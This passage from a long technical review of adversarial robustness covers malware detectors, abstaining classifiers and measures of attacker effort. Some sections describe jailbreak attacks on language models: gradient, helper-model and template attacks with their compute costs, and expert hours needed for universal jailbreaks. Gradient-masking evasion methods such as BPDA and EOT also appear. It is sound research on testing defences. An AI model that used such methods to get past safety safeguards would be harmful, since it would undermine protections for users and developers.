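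They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either kind of detector flagged it. One such pair caught 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Its monotone detector caught 56% on its own, and no number of additions could hide those programs. An attacker could still evade the ordinary detector, so an unlimited attack could reduce the pair's detection rate to 56% but no lower.

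A detector that flags every program would also be impossible to evade. It would be 78% accurate on Incer and colleagues' data, where 78% of the programs counted as malicious, but it would block all legitimate software. The monotone detector is not trivial in this way, because it lets 99% of harmless programs through.

### What a monotone detector gives up

A monotone detector can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. If a harmless program has all the features of a malicious one and others too, the detector must give the harmless program at least as high a score. It then has to miss the malicious program or raise a false alarm about the harmless one. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that this problem affects 32% of Android malware when the detector reads a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it reads every feature.

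Herzog and colleagues tested detectors on Android apps from 2022 to 2024. Their attackers inserted up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The strongest attacker knew the whole model and always added the fragment that lowered the score most. The table compares ordinary detectors with monotone versions by F1 score and evasion rate. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The evasion rate is the share of previously detected malware that the strongest attacker got past the detector.

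| Type of detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion rate, ordinary | Evasion rate, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Set-based network (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets, designed by Herzog and colleagues, turns each feature into a list of 200 numbers, keeps the largest value at each position across all features, and adds up those values using weights that can't be negative. A new feature can raise the largest value at a position but never lower it, so the score can't fall. Only the last step needs the restriction on weights, so the network can still learn a complicated reading of each feature. Restricting the last step alone is enough only if added features can't lower the values that reach it. In DeepDrebin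 they can, because it sums numbers that may be negative. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only DeepDrebin's last layer, the attacker still evaded it every time. A version of MalSets that sums non-negative values instead of taking the largest also resisted every attack, though its F1 score was slightly lower, at 36.3%.

Ordinary detectors do better when retrained on attacked apps. When Herzog and colleagues included attacked malware in the monthly retraining, the best ordinary detector reached an F1 score of 36.7%, close to MalSets' 38.4%. Against an attacker who kept adding code until the detector was confidently wrong, the best score for an ordinary detector was 34.1%. So the monotone guarantee matters most before the defender has seen the attack.

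Gimenez and colleagues show that the guarantee depends on two conditions. The allowed changes must never lower a feature's value, and the classifier's score must never fall when a feature's value rises. Many common features fail the first condition. For example, if a histogram records each byte value's share of a file, adding text lowers the shares of byte values that the text doesn't contain.

Eight automated attacks were run on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. Monotone decision trees resisted every attack when they used 40 features chosen by hand to be hard to lower. When they used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes histograms attackers can lower, they resisted the attacks on only 73.5% of the programs, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees. The monotonicity constraint gave no added protection when attackers could lower the features.

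Ordinary trees using the 40 chosen features resisted the attacks on 99.0% of the programs. They were also much better than the monotone trees at telling malware from harmless software, with a 92.3% chance of scoring a random malicious program above a random harmless one, compared with 76.2%. The ordinary trees look like the better choice on these numbers, but a stronger attack might lower the 99.0%, because each attack ran for at most 60 seconds and saw only the detector's output.

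Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that every detector able to withstand a set of changes is monotone once programs are described by suitable features. In a simple version, the only feature is the detector's own verdict, scored 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". If the allowed changes can never turn "malicious" into "harmless", they can never lower that feature, and the detector is monotone in it. This doesn't help anyone find good features.

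The main objection is that the attacker is too limited. Microsoft acknowledges, in an explanation of monotone models, that an attacker could evade one by removing malicious features. Incer and colleagues think malware authors could probably find other ways to do what an imported function does, though not trivially. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal, disguise and attacks on the training data from their threat model. The proof covers an unlimited number of additions, but attackers who can also remove features may still succeed.

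Malicious behavior may be harder to remove when the detector uses logs of what a program does as it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the monotonicity constraint to these logs, so each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. Harmless-looking activity can't offset an earlier malicious action, but the attacker can still look for a different way to do the damage.

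### Features that the attacker can't change

If a model uses only features that the attacker can't change, its answer can't change either. Most models mix fixed and changeable features. For a linear model, let $c$ be the bias plus the contribution of the fixed features, and let $M$ be the set of changeable features, each between 0 and 1. The label is safe from any attack if

$$|c| > \sum_{i \in M} |w_i|$$

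The classifier that always answers "cat" is the extreme case, in which the attacker controls every pixel and only the biases are fixed.

Suppose a bank's model approves loans when the score is positive. An applicant can change what they write on the form but not their record of past defaults. If the form can add at most 2 to the score, an applicant whose record contributes −3 can't get approved whatever they write, while one whose record contributes −1 might. The model gives different applicants different answers, yet an unlimited attack on the form fails for some of them. The attack's success rate would level off below 100% even if the search worked perfectly.

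Real features are rarely so clearly divided. Gimenez and colleagues consider this approach hopeless for malware if used alone, because attackers can change almost every feature at least partly. They could even forge a trusted signature by stealing the signing key. Features can also depend on one another, so an attacker can't set each one freely. *Adversarial Robustness with Nonuniform Perturbations* builds such dependencies into adversarial training for malware, credit risk and spam. The resulting models resist realistic attacks better, but unlike relying on a fixed feature, this training guarantees nothing against unlimited changes.

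### Why abstention alone isn't enough

Some models can also avoid errors by refusing to label suspicious inputs. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, count an attack as successful only if the model gives a wrong label, so a model that always refuses has no adversarial errors. To rule out this trivial solution, they count every refusal on an unaltered input as an error, which gives that model a 100% error rate when there is no attack.

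Even under this scoring, an unbounded attack can defeat an image classifier if the original label remains the standard of correctness. The attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a ship, and there is no basis for rejecting the new image.

Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest method abstains on any image within a distance $\gamma$ of the model's decision boundary. Let $F(t)$ be the share of images whose distance to the boundary is less than $t$, with negative distances for images that the model already gets wrong. For an attack with budget ε, they prove that

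$$\text{ordinary error} = F(\gamma), \qquad \text{adversarial error} \leq F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$$

The second formula holds because the attacker has to push the image across the boundary and then a further $\gamma$ to leave the region where the model abstains. With a budget of 8 levels and $\gamma$ = 3, only images less than 5 levels from the boundary are at risk. But as ε grows, $F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$ rises towards 100% and the guarantee disappears.

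Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit that applies to every method of abstaining. Tramèr calls a classifier that can reject inputs a detector. A detector is robust on an image $x$ at budget ε if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of it. From any such detector, we can build an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

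1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search the images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most ε/2 to get $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 must find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

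$$D(x, x') \leq D(x, \hat{x}) + D(\hat{x}, x') \leq \varepsilon$$

The detector accepts $x'$ and is robust at distance ε, so its label for $x'$ is correct.

For an unbounded attack on images, ε is 1 and ε/2 is 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, the grey-image argument limits any classifier to 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes. Therefore no detector can be robust on more than 10% of images at ε = 1, however it decides when to abstain.

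Tramèr mainly uses the result to check claims at smaller budgets. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the detectors' original evaluations used only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, so the reported results are more likely overestimates than unnoticed breakthroughs.

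The reduction has two limits. For a deep network, the search in step 2 is far too hard in practice, so a fast robust detector might exist even if no fast classifier matches it. Tramèr doubts that this gap explains the published results, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, a block of pixels the attacker may repaint, doesn't obey it, since two small patches in opposite corners don't make one small patch.

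Tramèr also proves the reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If an altered image within ε of the original were accepted with a wrong label, the point halfway between them would need both the right label and the wrong one. The detector loses clean accuracy because it also rejects unaltered images near the decision boundary.

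### A contest with no limit on the image

The swap counts as a successful attack only because the model's answer is still judged against the original label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which people label the attacker's image instead. The model must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. The attacker has full access to the model and can submit any image. To win, the attacker needs one image that every human judge considers clearly a bird and the model calls a bicycle, or the reverse.

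In the bird-or-bicycle contest, an attacker gains nothing by replacing a bird with a bicycle, because "bicycle" becomes the right answer. A model with perfect judgement could therefore resist an attacker with no limit on perturbation size. Carlini and Goodfellow worked on both this contest and the 2019 checklist, under which evaluators should expect unbounded attacks to succeed 100% of the time. The two positions are compatible because the checklist assumes that the original label stays correct, while the contest uses the label that fits the changed image.

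The organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, to exclude models that always abstain. Models could abstain on anything else. The first model to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. Surviving that long would have been good evidence of robustness, but not proof.

The contest apparently never reached its main phase. The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, and the main phase would start once someone had conclusively solved it, according to GitHub's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page. The warm-up looked difficult at first. One ordinary network on the leaderboard scored between 2.5% and 98.8%, depending on the test, even when it could abstain on a fifth of the images. According to an April 2020 project update reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Chongli Qin and colleagues claimed to have solved the warm-up, and the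 organisers were checking the claim and preparing the main contest. The last code change listed on Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page is from September 2020.

### Unlimited changes in a random direction

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) let the attacker move a network's features any distance, but only along a randomly chosen line or within a random subspace of more dimensions. The features are the list of numbers the network computes just before choosing a label. Small changes to an image can move these features a long way. Balcan, Blum and colleagues assume that the change to the image is small, so the true label stays the same.

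Without abstention, the attacker provably wins often. Any classifier with at least two classes has some class in which nearly every example, when moved far enough in a random direction, changes label with probability at least $1/2 - \delta$, where δ can be as small as we like.

The proof starts with a ball in feature space so large that centring it on one example or another hardly changes what it contains. A classifier that can't abstain has to label every point in the ball, so at least one class fills no more than half of it. For an example of that class, the chance that a random point in the ball has a different label is at least about one half. The direction from the example to that point is random, so an attacker given a random direction succeeds at least as often.

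The classifier's decision boundary can protect one class, but that leaves another vulnerable. Monotone malware detectors similarly protect the "malicious" verdict, but anyone can cause a false alarm by adding suspicious features to a harmless program.

With abstention, a simple method works. Compare the input's features with those of the training examples. If the nearest is within a distance τ, return its label, and otherwise abstain. The attacker now has to land within τ of a training example from another class. Suppose the nearest such example is at distance $r$, and τ is much smaller than $r$. Few directions pass that close to it, and the fraction shrinks rapidly as the number of features grows. For $m$ training examples, $n$ features and a single random line, the chance of a wrong label is at most

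$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r}\right)^{n-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $c\tau/r$ were 1/2, with 50,000 examples and 512 features, this would be below $10^{-149}$.

A small τ makes the model safer, but it also makes it abstain more often on unaltered images. Balcan and colleagues prove that such refusals are rare if there are enough training examples and each class forms dense clusters. Real features are less tidy, so they also delete training examples that lie too close to another class. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 512 features, using an exact calculation of the best attack along each random line. These are the results for networks trained with labels:

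| Method | Wrong label, no attack | Wrong label, under attack | Abstains, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no abstention | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| τ = 3, no examples deleted | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| τ = 2, no examples deleted | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 2, examples within 2 of another class deleted | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| τ = 3, examples within 3 of another class deleted | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

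With τ = 2 and the close examples deleted, the attack raised the error rate by only 0.7 points, though the model also abstained on 3.3% of unaltered images. Because the attack was calculated exactly, a poor search can't explain the small increase. It also matters where the model abstains. Balcan and colleagues note that a linear classifier that abstains only near its boundary would still fail, because the attacker can move far past the boundary. Their method abstains wherever no training examples are nearby, which is almost everywhere in the space.

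However, the attacker controls only one dimension out of 512 and can't choose which. If some directions are more likely than others, but none by more than a factor κ, the bound on the error grows by about the same factor. An attacker who can choose any direction can move the features onto a training example of another class, and Balcan and colleagues accept that this attacker always succeeds. PGD chooses its direction using the gradient, so the theorem doesn't show that a real network would withstand an unbounded PGD attack.

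### Attacks that aim for a refusal

In all these results for abstaining models, a refusal under attack counts as harmless. Laidlaw and Feizi give the example of a self-driving car that comes to a controlled stop when it can't identify an object. This is much better than a crash, but an attacker could exploit it to block a road. An attacker could similarly overwhelm the analysts who review the programs that a malware detector abstains on.

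Other evaluators have counted refusals as failures. Under the rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, any legitimate input that a model didn't classify counted as a success for the attacker. Scored this way, Balcan and colleagues' method would have no robustness, because moving an image's features far enough along any line takes them more than τ from every training example, which lets the attacker force a refusal on every image.

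## The view that attacker effort is what should be measured

The first two views are about whether an unlimited attack can succeed. A third view is that evaluators should measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed. On this view, a model that fails on the first attempt is less secure than one that fails only on the millionth, even if an attacker with unlimited time would defeat both.

Athalye and colleagues disagree. Suppose two defences are equally robust, but finding an adversarial example takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second. In their view, the second defence's robustness "has not increased".

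Security engineers usually rate a system by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose rating language models the same way. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, rather than to make models perfectly robust.

### Why a delay may be worth little

Athalye and colleagues' experiments show how easily an attacker can overcome a delay by using more computation. They tested stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off a random selection of neurons each time the network runs. The gradient therefore changes from run to run, so a single gradient is a poor guide. They averaged ten gradients at every step, which made each step take about ten times as much computation. After they also fixed a numerical fault, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget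 of 8/255.

Another defence resizes each ImageNet picture by a random amount and pads it with a blank border. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, and dismissed a stronger one, covering more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". But the defence has only 12,528 combinations of size and position, and Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by using a sample of them. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

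A measured delay also depends on the best attack known at the time. Chao Pan and colleagues' attack, described earlier, needed about a fiftieth of AutoAttack's forward passes on the leading CIFAR-10 model, so the computation needed to attack that model fell sharply even though the model hadn't changed. By contrast, if a model has no errors within ε, no better algorithm will find one.

### Why effort still matters

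An evaluation that ignores attacker effort can give very different models the same score. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine asking two models to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. An evaluation that allows ten attempts scores the attack as 100% successful on both.

Encryption is a more extreme case. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, so an attacker who tries them all is certain to find it. At a billion billion guesses per second, this would take about ten trillion years. The encryption is secure in practice, even though it would have no security against an attacker with unlimited computation.

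Encryption differs from the ten-second defence in how the attacker's work grows as the defender does more. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and adds almost no work for the user. Doubling the key length from 64 bits to 128 multiplies the attacker's work by $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion, which is more than any plausible improvement in hardware could make up for.

A tenfold delay is a constant factor, which an attacker can cancel by using ten times as many computers. If stacking such defences multiplied their delays, the total delay would grow exponentially with the number of defences. But Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences usually isn't much stronger than the strongest defence in it.

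A constant-factor increase in cost can still deter an attacker who pays for every attack and expects a modest return. If an attack costs \$30 and earns \$100, a tenfold increase in cost makes it unprofitable. The same increase won't stop someone who needs only one success or can reuse a successful attack many times. Athalye and colleagues are right about the increase from one second to ten, but their example doesn't show that effort never matters.

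### What the hardness results imply

Some attacks on neural networks can take an infeasible amount of computation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network has an input in a given region that produces a given kind of output. Finding an adversarial example within a budget is a problem of this type.

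NP-complete means that a solution is easy to check, but that a fast method for always finding one could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is easy here because the network is linear once we know which units are on, and standard methods can then quickly determine whether that pattern allows an error. But a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ possible patterns, a number with 91 digits.

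To show that the search is hard, Katz and colleagues encoded logic puzzles as networks. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" then becomes

$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (x_1 + x_2 + (1 - x_3))\big)$$

which needs a single ReLU unit and equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up these values for all the conditions in the puzzle. (Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) The total equals the number of conditions only if the inputs solve the whole puzzle, so an attacker who could always find such an input quickly could solve any puzzle of this kind.

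This worst-case proof shows that some networks are hard to attack unless P = NP, but it doesn't show that trained image classifiers are among them. PGD often defeats ordinary classifiers in a few steps. In practice, the hardness is a bigger problem for defenders, who have to rule out every pattern to prove that a model is robust.

Garg, Jha and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a defender could deliberately use computational hardness, as cryptographers do. They constructed learning tasks on which a classifier resists every attacker limited to polynomial time but fails against one with unlimited computation. In a simplified version, whoever supplies the images attaches a digital signature to each one. Anyone can check a signature, but only the supplier can easily produce one. The model rejects any image whose signature doesn't match.

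An attacker who alters an image needs a new signature for it. A valid one exists and is short enough to fit within the perturbation budget. An attacker with unlimited computation can try every possible signature until one works, while a realistic attacker would have to break the signature scheme. The model therefore has adversarial examples within the budget that nobody can feasibly find. Garg and colleagues also proved that such tasks can exist only if some NP problems are hard on typical cases as well as in the worst case.

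Signatures don't help against an attacker with an unlimited perturbation budget if the model is still judged against the original label. The attacker can replace a signed photograph of a cat with a signed photograph of a ship, which takes almost no computation. Signatures work only because the budget is too small to turn one signed image into another.

Most photographs carry no signature, so the construction doesn't protect ordinary classifiers. A trained network might happen to be hard to attack, but other defences also seemed hard to attack until Athalye and colleagues broke them with a different search method.

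### Measuring cost with risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the cost of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. They count floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications a computer performs, in units of a trillion (TFLOPs). If a model has $N$ parameters and processes $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), one forward pass costs about

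$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

They tested three kinds of attack, which differ mainly in how many such passes each step requires. The most expensive follows gradients. It costs

$$c = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N L_{\text{opt}} + 2N L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

per step. The first term covers 128 trial inputs of length $L_{\text{opt}}$ plus the gradient computation, which counts as three more passes. The second is the cost of the model's reply, and the third is the cost of a separate judge model that decides whether the reply is harmful. A cheaper attack drops the first term and adds one pass through a helper model. The cheapest fills in ready-made templates and pays only for the reply and the judge.

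Each attack takes up to ten steps on each harmful request and stops when it succeeds. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used per request. For example, if a step takes 10 TFLOPs and the attack succeeds on half the requests at the first step, the average after two steps is 15 TFLOPs, because only the other half need a second step. The main summary figure is the average computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

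The experiments covered ten models from three families. Each combination of model and attack ran with ten random seeds on two benchmarks, one of 200 harmful requests and one of 100. These are the average costs, in TFLOPs, of reaching 50% on the larger benchmark for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model:

| Parameters | Gradient attack | Attack with a helper model | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
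| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much effort on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack takes only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose whichever method takes less effort, so the template column is a better guide to the model's security. Within ten steps, the template attack succeeded on 99% of requests at 0.5 billion parameters and still succeeded on 94% at 7 billion.

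Most of the twentyfold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a bigger model. With inputs of 100 tokens, the first term in the formula is about 13 TFLOPs per step for the smallest model and 183 for the largest, a ratio of 14. The attack therefore reached 50% in roughly one or two steps at either size. The defender also needs about 14 times as much compute to answer each ordinary request, so the attacker's compute has hardly grown relative to the defender's.

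Some of the table's absolute figures may also undercount the judge's compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. Their judge has 8 billion parameters, so by the formula one verdict takes at least about 29 TFLOPs, and several totals in the table are lower than that. A full count would add proportionally more to the smallest model's compute total and bring the ratio below 20.

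### What "∞" means on these curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues list the effort needed to reach a 50% success rate as "∞" when an attack didn't reach that rate within ten queries. One version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has an "∞" for both the gradient attack, which had succeeded on 31% of requests by the tenth step, and the attack with a helper model, which had reached 42%. Nothing suggests that either attack had converged, so more steps might have taken either one past 50%.

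In one case, more steps of the same attack seem unlikely to help. Ehghaghi and colleagues computed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on a different model with 8 billion parameters. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off near 15%. To do better, an attacker probably needs another method, so extrapolating this curve wouldn't give a useful work factor.

The curves also show that further training can reduce the computation needed to attack a model. The version of Tulu 3 with the two "∞" entries comes from the first stage of training after the base model. By the final stage, the gradient attack reached 50% at 503.6 TFLOPs, and the template attack needed 25.7 TFLOPs, down from 52.4. Similarly, the gradient attack succeeded on only 36% of requests for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but on 67% for a version with extra safety training. The safety-trained version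 did better against the other two attacks, though only at higher levels of computation for the one with a helper model. As with robust accuracy, which model ranks higher can depend on the budget.

Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence, so an attacker who tailored the method might need less effort.

### How attack and defence computation grow together

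Defenders can use more computation too, for example on adversarial training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from additional computation. They turned Pythia, a family of open language models, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

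Increasing model size alone didn't reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, a gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million. Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

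Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding on 2% of emails as the defender trains for longer. On logarithmic scales, the trend for each model size has a slope $s$ below 1, which means that

$$\text{attack computation needed} \propto (\text{defence computation})^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled the amount of training would force the attacker to do only 41% more work, and making attacks take ten times as much work would require a hundred times as much training. In encryption, by contrast, a little extra work by the defender multiplies the attacker's work. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

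However, the slope compares how fast each side's compute grows, not the total each side uses. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments runs a new search for every email, so a defender facing millions of attacks might still use less compute overall. Larger models also shifted the trend in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if that continues.

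Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested part of this idea by reanalysing their public data. Canale registered the method before looking at any outcome. The question was how much adversarial training a spam classifier with $N$ parameters needs before a gradient attack of 128 iterations succeeds at most 10% of the time. Across eight model sizes and 16 training runs, the answer was

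$$\text{defence computation} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest model in the reanalysis, with 2.6 billion parameters, is about 340 times the size of the smallest. By this formula it needs about 33 times as much defence computation. As a share of the computation for the original training, the cost falls from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

The compute needed to run 128 iterations grows roughly in proportion to $N$, because every iteration runs the model. So the defence needed against this attack grew more slowly than the compute the attack used, which fits Howe and colleagues' suggestion. But a real attacker doesn't have to stop at 128 iterations.

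The exponent was also below 1 on the other three tasks, at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, though the last was too uncertain for Canale's rule to classify. The result depends heavily on the training method. Models trained only against random insertions did not meet the target at any size, and the gradient attack's success rate against them never fell below 15%.

The comparison between sizes is also flawed because, to keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, with attacks that strengthened faster. Canale thinks this probably inflated the effort needed to attack the small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a training recipe, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether Canale is right.

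### Computation spent when the model answers

A defender can also use more computation on each answer by letting the model reason for longer before it replies, as Zaremba and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba's group found longer reasoning drove the success rates of many text attacks towards zero but helped much less with altered images. Those images fooled an OpenAI reasoning model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown.

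McDonald and colleagues suspected that extra computation helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. They compared three similar models that answer questions about images and had different amounts of adversarial training. PGD altered each picture until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The defence was an instruction to trust a written description over the picture, with the description repeated up to five times to make the model process more text. At a budget of 64/255, the average number of PGD steps needed was:

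| Adversarial training | No instruction | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The model with heavy adversarial training gained far more than the others. At the smaller budget of 16/255, the lightly trained model also improved, from 18.8 steps to 27.2, and the heavily trained one withstood all 100 steps.

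Most of the gain at 64/255 came from including the instruction at all. Going from one description to five added about 12 steps, but the standard error on each average was more than eight, so this could be chance. Repetition also gives the description more emphasis, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of computation. Even the full increase, from 25 steps to 63, is only a factor of 2.5, which wouldn't count as robustness by Athalye and colleagues' standard.

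A second experiment used real reasoning and measured accuracy on 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool chatbots. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model and from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one. The model without adversarial training improved from 38% to 44.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant by McDonald and colleagues' threshold. That gain is only 3 points below the lightly trained model's, a small difference for a test of this size. Results from two much larger models without adversarial training gave stronger support, as one gained only half a point and the other gained five, and neither gain was significant.

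Longer answers make each attempt more expensive for the attacker, but they also make every harmless question more expensive for the defender. McDonald and colleagues also cite evidence that longer reasoning can increase the risk when attackers can see the reasoning or when the model acts autonomously.

### How many expert hours recent models withstand

Official testers often measure effort in working hours, which reflect the human skill that a count of operations leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as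 long. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

Attack times vary widely even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, which took about six hours in 2026 to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

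More capable models aren't necessarily harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures attacker effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers reliably jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under \$300 each, but did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It uses a ">" sign where testers found no universal jailbreak. This is clearer than "∞" because it doesn't suggest that the cost is infinite, though a better search might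 still succeed for less.

The effort required depends heavily on the attacker's skill. On the two models that proved vulnerable, expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches. The UK institute expects a novice would need far longer than the 7 hours its experts took.

These hours and dollars mostly measure the effort of discovering a jailbreak, and using one that somebody else has found can take much less. The institute's 10-minute result came from a publicly known weakness, while the 7-hour one required a new jailbreak. An attacker who breaks one user's encryption key has to start again for the next user, but a universal jailbreak can work for anyone until the company fixes it. The company can't fix it on open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

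## Telling a failed search from a robust model

If an unbounded attack on a classifier has a success rate below 100%, either the attack missed a successful input or the model is one of the exceptions. An evaluator can find out which by submitting test images from other classes, as described earlier.

That settles the unbounded case, but evaluators usually care about a small budget, where the attacker can't swap one image for another. They need to know why the unbounded search failed, because the same fault may have inflated the robust accuracy at 8/255. Common causes are too few steps and gradient masking, where successful inputs exist but the model's gradients don't lead to them.

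### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They describe three kinds and a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the model contains an operation with no useful derivative or because of numerical errors. Rounding is a typical example. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though a slightly larger change could alter the label. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if a similar smooth function had taken the place of the rounding. If a defence first applies some operation $g$ that barely changes the image, the attacker can simply leave $g$ out of the gradient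 calculation:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Attacks that also used the smooth function in the forward pass were much less effective or did not work at all.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time the model runs. An attacker can counter them with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random choices, as in the attacks on neuron pruning and random resizing described earlier.

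Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a computation many times, feeding each output into the next round. Over 100 rounds, a gradient that halves each round shrinks by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and one that is multiplied by 1.5 each round grows by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{17}$. Defences that "purify" an image before classifying it often have this problem. An attacker can avoid needing the purifier's gradient through reparameterisation, which means searching only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged.

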